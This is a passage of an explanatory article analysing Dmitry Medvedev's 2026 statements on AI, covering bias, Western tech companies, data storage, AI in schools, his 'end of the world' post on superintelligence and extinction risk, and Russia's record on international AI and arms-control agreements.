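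The disagreement is partly about what counts as bias. UN human rights investigators documented the killing of dozens of civilians in Bucha by Russian forces. A chatbot that reports this contradicts the Russian government, but that does not make it biased. A fair test would have to look at subjects on which informed people disagree, or at what a model leaves out about Russian history and literature. Neither Putin nor Medvedev has offered evidence of that kind.

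### "A hostile position"

By 2026 Medvedev was complaining about Western companies much more than about Yandex. Answering questions at the Festival of New Media on 28 August, he said that the biggest AI companies are mostly Western and mostly carry out their governments' policies. "Willingly or unwillingly", he said, they take a hostile position toward Russia. RIA Novosti and the news site Life.ru both quoted the remarks. (The translations of Medvedev's 2026 statements in this section are new.)

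In Life.ru's longer quotation, Medvedev says that the companies "cut us off" or give Russia's enemy information, "including targeting data". The first accusation is largely true. The chip designer Nvidia stopped supplying Russia almost immediately after the 2022 invasion, as Dobrynin notes, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots there. The second is true of at least one company. In 2023 Alex Karp, the chief executive of the American data-analysis firm Palantir, said that its software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Palantir does not make chatbots, though, and Medvedev did not say which companies he meant.

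The accusation of motive is harder to assess. A company that stops selling chips to Russia because American law forbids it is following its government and may have no view of Russia. Medvedev's phrase "willingly or unwillingly" allows for this, but it also makes his claim almost impossible to disprove. He did not mention, at least in these reports, that the sanctions were a response to the invasion.

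Western technology and AI corporations are making it more urgent to protect the personal data of people who use public chatbots, Medvedev said, according to a 26 October report in the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty. The worry is sensible, because people type medical, financial and family details into chatbots, and a foreign company stores them under foreign law. Russia has already acted on similar concerns about household devices. An expert told Life.ru that a new national standard requires the AI and servers behind such devices to be in Russia, because robot vacuum cleaners, smart speakers and baby monitors had been sending data abroad.

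Keeping data in Russia protects it from foreign governments but not from the Russian government, which is probably the greater risk for a Russian who asks a chatbot about the war. Russian law requires many online services to store users' messages and hand them to the security services on request.

### AI in schools

On 10 November, Medvedev chaired a meeting of the presidium of the presidential council for science and education about AI in Russian schools and universities. He wrote on MAX afterward that AI should not replace the process of education or "block the skills of independent thinking" and pupils' own creative abilities, RIA Novosti reported. He asked for the right conditions for bringing AI into teaching and did not propose a ban. Less than two weeks earlier, Russia's education inspectorate had said that it was pointless to fight AI.

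Good evidence supports this concern. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than pupils without one, but did 17 percent worse than them in a later exam taken without it. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints instead of answers, largely removed the harm. The effect therefore depends on the chatbot's design, which supports Medvedev's emphasis on conditions.

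At the meeting he also said that teachers use AI too, but that people don't talk about how they then arrive at test results or decide on homework. Lenta.ru, citing TASS, reported this and noted that Putin had backed a plan for a specialised model for teachers and pupils.

Such a model could be an improvement if it gives hints and checks reasoning. But it would also bring the dispute of 2024 into the classroom, because a state model for schools would have to answer questions about Bucha and Bandera. Officials who think a child should have only one answer would presumably want to choose that answer, which would conflict with encouraging independent thinking.

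### "Neocolonialists"

Medvedev made his broadest accusation on 16 November, at the general assembly of the international anti-neocolonial movement For the Freedom of Nations!, which United Russia launched in 2024. He said "neocolonialists in the form of American technological giants" had a steady interest in spreading AI, which he called "their new instrument of domination" over the peoples of the Global South and East and a way to get at personal data. He added that people everywhere were now ready to leave strategic decisions to algorithms, and that the owners and heads of the largest multinational corporations stood to gain most. RIA Novosti gave no examples of such decisions.

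Of these concerns, only the concentration of AI computing power can be checked, and it is real. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in their dataset and China about 15 percent, leaving about a tenth for all other countries. The gap between companies is also wide. A source familiar with Sber told Dobrynin that the company had accumulated around 9,000 specialised AI chips between the invasion and early 2025, though this figure is unconfirmed. Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024 alone.

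The comparison with colonialism did not originate in Russia either. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argued in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that technology companies take data from people's lives much as colonial powers took land and resources. But they applied the argument to Chinese companies as well as American ones. Medvedev does not count China among the colonizers, and if his "East" includes China, he counts it among the victims. This makes little sense, because China has the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power.

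American companies make money from spreading AI, which gives them an obvious motive other than domination. Countries could still become dependent on them without anyone planning it. Medvedev had complained in August that these companies cut Russia off, and in November that they were too keen to spread their technology. The complaints are compatible because a supplier can do the most damage by withdrawing once its customers rely on it. Russia's loss of Nvidia's chips is a fair example.

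The same reasoning applies to the Russian alternative. In a February 2026 interview covered by TASS's *Medvedev highlights Russia's push to compete in AI 'race,' create generative AI*, Medvedev promoted Russia's effort to create its own generative AI. In July, Gref publicly accused Yandex of building its latest model on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yandex denied it. But unnamed industry analysts cited by Respublica say most Russian developers build on Qwen or DeepSeek, another Chinese model, because sanctions have made it too expensive to train a large model from scratch.

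## Whether AI will destroy humanity, and what states should do

Medvedev's gloomier statements about AI in 2026 alternated with calmer ones. In February he told reporters that Russia had to keep up in AI, in May he distanced himself from Elon Musk's pessimism, and in a September post he called the destruction of humanity by AI a hazy prospect. In that post he also gave his clearest account of what governments should do about AI and why he thinks they won't.

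### The race and the nuclear club

On 2 February 2026 Medvedev gave an interview to TASS, Reuters and Wargonzo, a pro-war Russian blogging project. He said, in TASS's translation, that new technologies, above all AI, would drive "the fate of humanity". He spoke of the danger in one mild sentence, about the challenges to expect "when we don't participate personally in decision-making". He said Russia was in the race along with others, and that the most important thing was "to not lag too far behind".

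Medvedev's goal was modest. Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but Medvedev did not claim that Russia would lead. He named the US, China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and several European countries as making progress on generative AI. He said only that Russia was working on it and that he hoped it would succeed. Yandex and Sberbank had offered the public chatbots for almost three years by then, so he presumably did not think very highly of those chatbots.

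Medvedev also said that fewer countries have fairly modern generative AI than have nuclear weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. His own list of countries with such AI includes at least six or seven, and South Korea, Canada, Japan and India have also trained large models, so the total is more than nine. The comparison is true only for the most advanced models, nearly all of which come from the US and China. Still, it suggests he sees AI partly as a mark of a great power, and one that Russia must have.

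### Musk's pessimism

The May remark is less substantial than its headline suggests. TASS's *Prominent politician says Musk's pessimism regarding AI not shared in Russia* reports a conversation on 1 May with staff of the Almazov medical research centre in St. Petersburg. The page gives no year, but it mentions Musk's testimony in the lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk had told the court that AI could pose an existential threat like the one in *The Terminator*.

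Speaking to doctors about diagnosis, Medvedev said that a doctor and an AI can equally make a mistake, but that a human has the final say. For "the rest", he said, one could ask Musk, who was much more downbeat. He added that "we don't share his pessimism". The remark about Musk was an aside, and Medvedev gave no reason for thinking Musk wrong about extinction.

A human's final say is also less reassuring than Medvedev made it sound, because a person who can correct a machine's mistakes can also overrule it when it is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult a chatbot did barely better than those who could not, while the chatbot working alone scored higher than both groups.

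### "On AI and the end of the world"

Medvedev published the post on Telegram and MAX on the morning of 14 September 2026, under the title "On AI and the end of the world". News outlets quoted different parts of it. The translations here are new.

Medvedev began with the growing unease about uncontrolled AI development. He asked whether such fears were real, given that "know-it-alls" such as Musk had been voicing them for years, and answered that "they are real", according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper.

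He then criticized the developers. According to Argumenty i Fakty, he thinks they are disingenuous when they say that humanity has rushed into using AI. "They are not afraid for you and me, or for Sapiens as a whole," he wrote, as quoted by Govorit Moskva. He said they also do not fear that an AI "grown insolent with its own power" will destroy humanity. RT quotes him as calling that prospect "quite hazy".

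Medvedev thinks software that uses advanced AI to run a large factory or transport hub could definitely cause colossal damage. It might make planes collide in the air or destroy a nuclear power plant. According to Vesti, the news site of Russian state television, he said people would then sue the creators of AI for billions, or would simply smear their brains "(human ones)" over the wall. He therefore believes the developers fear for their money and their lives.

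The timing suggests that Medvedev was answering Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who two days earlier had called for a coordinated slowdown so that people would not lose control of more powerful models. According to Expert's *Глава Anthropic призвал замедлить темпы развития мощных моделей ИИ* (2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach a critical level could greatly reduce the risk. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had made a similar appeal on 7 September.

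Medvedev is right that developers worry about liability. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. But a company that mainly feared lawsuits would be unwise to say publicly that its product may escape control, because a plaintiff could use the statement to show that the company knew of the risk. Some of the warnings also predate the products. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

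Lawsuits can't explain all of these warnings, though Medvedev may be right about some executives' motives. People with less to lose in court have said much the same. Expert's *Дональд Трамп ответил на призывы главы Anthropic замедлить разработку ИИ* (2026) reports that two employees left Anthropic over safety in September 2026. One of them, Joe Benton, warned that companies are building machines far smarter than any person and that "we may not survive this". Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, wants governments to ban developing extremely powerful systems.

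### How hazy the prospect is

The headlines made "hazy" seem more definite than it is. The Russian word, *tumannyi*, means foggy, and describes a prospect that nobody can see clearly rather than an unlikely one.

On that reading he has a point. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 percent, and more than a third put it at 10 percent or higher. The survey is old by the standards of the field, and nobody has a reliable method for producing such numbers. But this uncertainty is a poor reason to worry less, because a 5 percent chance of everyone dying would, on average, kill far more people than a certain plane crash.

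The accidents he describes are easier to assess, because something similar has happened. In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, many of them Russian schoolchildren. The airliner's automatic collision-avoidance system told the crew to climb, but the air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. Two years later a Russian architect who had lost his wife and both children in the crash killed the controller. None of the reports quotes Medvedev mentioning Überlingen, but the case supports his expectation that people will seek revenge on whoever they hold responsible, and it also shows that taking decisions away from machines can kill people.

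### "The mercy of the victor"

Medvedev wrote that the most obvious course would be for countries to try to agree on general principles for regulating AI, which would give everyone "at least some chance" of controlling its development. But he said the attempt would fail because of "the greed of corporations and the insatiability of human passions".

"So one thing remains: to count on the mercy of the victor," Medvedev continued, according to Lenta.ru, referring to AI, which he called "our beloved man-made clever fellow". According to Vesti, he also wrote that AI has no obvious emotions yet, but that nobody knows what "the great superintelligence" will be like. He concluded that perhaps it will take pity on its parents.

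This is sarcasm, but it fits badly with the earlier part of the post. If AI is the victor, people have lost control of it, and its mercy matters only if it could seriously harm them. Medvedev thus dismissed the developers' talk of extinction but ended the post with humanity at the mercy of a superintelligence. He may have just wanted a good last line. If he meant it, he considers loss of control likely and extinction one of several possible results.

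### Whether he contradicted himself

In his March article in *Expert*, Medvedev warned that a superintelligent AI would not be obliged to follow Asimov's laws. In September he called the prospect of AI destroying humanity hazy and wrote that nobody knows what a superintelligence will be like. The two positions are compatible if the danger is conditional, since the March article did not claim that anyone would build a superintelligence or that it would choose to kill people. Both imply that people could not rely on it to behave well.

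Medvedev may also have changed his mind, but his statements do not move steadily in one direction. He was upbeat in February, gloomy in March, dismissive of Musk's pessimism in May and alarmed in August, when he said there were already examples of AI getting out of control. The clearest shift is from that May dismissal to September, when he called Musk's fears real. This would mean he grew more worried over the summer, the opposite of what the September headlines suggested. But the May remark was brief and closely tied to medicine, so it is weak evidence of what he believed then.

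Medvedev was also speaking to different audiences. He told doctors who may have to work with AI that a human keeps the final say, and he told Reuters reporters that Russia was in the AI race. In the week of a parliamentary election, he gave his Telegram readers jokes about the end of the world and greedy corporations. These differences in audience explain his changes of tone well, but not why he kept returning to a superintelligence with unknown intentions, both in a business magazine and on Telegram.

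The simplest explanation of what Medvedev wrote is that he considers AI dangerous only under certain conditions, and that how frightening he made it sound depended on his audience. He still uses AI himself, as he admitted in September 2025, according to Govorit Moskva.

### Rules for the "world majority"

On 26 October, six weeks after writing that agreement between states would fail, Medvedev called for international rules at the third meeting of the standing committee of the For the Freedom of Nations! movement. He said "clear, transparent rules" should apply, rather than conditions in which one side dictates how others may use information technology and AI. RIA Novosti reported that he wanted the movement to propose ways to regulate the technology and to help the countries of the "world majority" (Russian officials' term for the non-Western world) adapt to it.

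These October rules were meant to stop the countries that own the technology from deciding who may use it, whereas the agreement in the September post was meant to control how AI develops. Maxim Oreshkin, who co-chairs Putin's commission on AI, had argued in July that AI must remain available to all countries, according to a headline on Vesti. Fair access is a reasonable demand, particularly from a country under sanctions, but wider access would not make a superintelligence merciful, and it could bring the accidents Medvedev expects to more places.

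The reports of the October speech give no details of the rules. To control development, an agreement would have to limit something measurable, such as the computing power used to train one model, and let outsiders check compliance. Medvedev raised external control and audit at the June 2021 meeting, but the September and October reports mention neither.

### Who stands in the way of an agreement

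Medvedev's claim that corporate greed prevents agreement is partly true. Companies lobby against rules that would cost them money. According to Expert, the two employees who left Anthropic both said competition pushes laboratories to spend too little on safety.

But in the week of the post, Altman and Musk backed fellow executive Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, while President Trump resisted it. Trump replied that the US led in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins in AI wins in everything". His economic adviser Kevin Hassett, however, called the proposal a reasonable step.

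The executives' appeals deserve some suspicion, because executives risk little by supporting a slowdown that depends on everyone else joining. Expert reported that Amodei had argued the US could keep its lead under a coordinated slowdown, which Moscow and Beijing are unlikely to find attractive. Even so, it is hard to blame only corporations when a president refuses what their leaders have asked for.

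Trump's reason is also close to Medvedev's own. Two countries might both be safer if both slowed down, but each might still press on for fear that the other will not stop. Medvedev showed that fear in February when he insisted that Russia must not lag too far behind. The fear can persist without greedy companies, and in Russia the distinction between company and state is blurred anyway, because the state owns just over half of Sberbank, one of the country's two main AI developers.

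Russia's record on autonomous weapons is the best test of the claim, since governments negotiate about them and corporations have no vote. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4. Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted against it. The resolution mainly asked the secretary-general for a report on governments' views, and it banned nothing. Russia voted no again in 2024 and in 2025, when the US and Israel did too. In the Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2024, 165 countries supported a broader resolution on military AI and only Russia and North Korea opposed it.

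Russian diplomats argue that talks on autonomous weapons belong in Geneva, where a group of government experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and that a second set of talks in New York would undermine the first. They also argue that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons could strike more accurately and so spare civilians, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

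The argument for Geneva has some merit, because the main military powers take part there and a treaty without them might achieve little. Russia, China and the US have all stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, for example. But the Geneva group decides by consensus, so any one country can block a result, and Russia has opposed negotiating a binding treaty there as well. Ten years after the talks began in 2014, they had produced only non-binding principles. A government that wanted the new treaties Medvedev hinted at in his *Expert* article would have little reason to insist on negotiating only in Geneva.

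Russia has been more cooperative on civilian AI. It joined the other members of UNESCO in adopting a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and it let two General Assembly resolutions on AI pass without a vote in 2024. In July 2025 the BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance, much as Medvedev had proposed in 2021. When the Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, Russia voted in favour and the US voted against. Other governments have kept Russia out of some talks. Britain, for example, did not invite it to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, so Medvedev's complaint that one side sets the terms has some basis. But none of the texts Russia has accepted is binding or restricts what its army can build.

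In April 2010, as president, Medvedev signed a binding agreement to limit a dangerous technology, the New START treaty with Barack Obama. It capped each side's deployed strategic nuclear warheads at 1,550 and allowed inspections to verify compliance. An equivalent for AI would be harder to verify, because training runs inside data centres are harder to count than missiles. Arms manufacturers did not cause New START to end, however. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, three days after the interview in which Medvedev compared AI with the nuclear club.
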